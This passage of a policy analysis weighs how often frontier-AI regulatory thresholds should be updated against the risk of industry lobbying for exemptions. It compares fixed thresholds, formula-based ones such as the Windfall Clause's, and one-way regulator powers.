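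Frequent updates are harder to defend because each revision would give companies another chance to ask for an exemption. Casper and colleagues suggest revising AI standards as often as every three or six months because the technology changes quickly. According to CBPP, other industries asked for their own relief from the minimum tax after Treasury guidance had exempted significant income of cryptocurrency, private equity and insurance companies. The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal agency to write and update the definition of a frontier model in consultation with the private sector, which could invite the same requests.

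Fixed thresholds attract lobbying too, as California's revenue threshold did before the bill passed. A formula leaves less to lobby over. The Windfall Clause's thresholds, for example, rise automatically with the world economy, and a law could lower its compute threshold each year as training became more efficient. Companies would then argue about how to measure efficiency, which is a narrower question than who deserves an exemption. A legislature could also let the regulator tighten a threshold but reserve the power to loosen it, which is the opposite of what the July FRONTIER text does.
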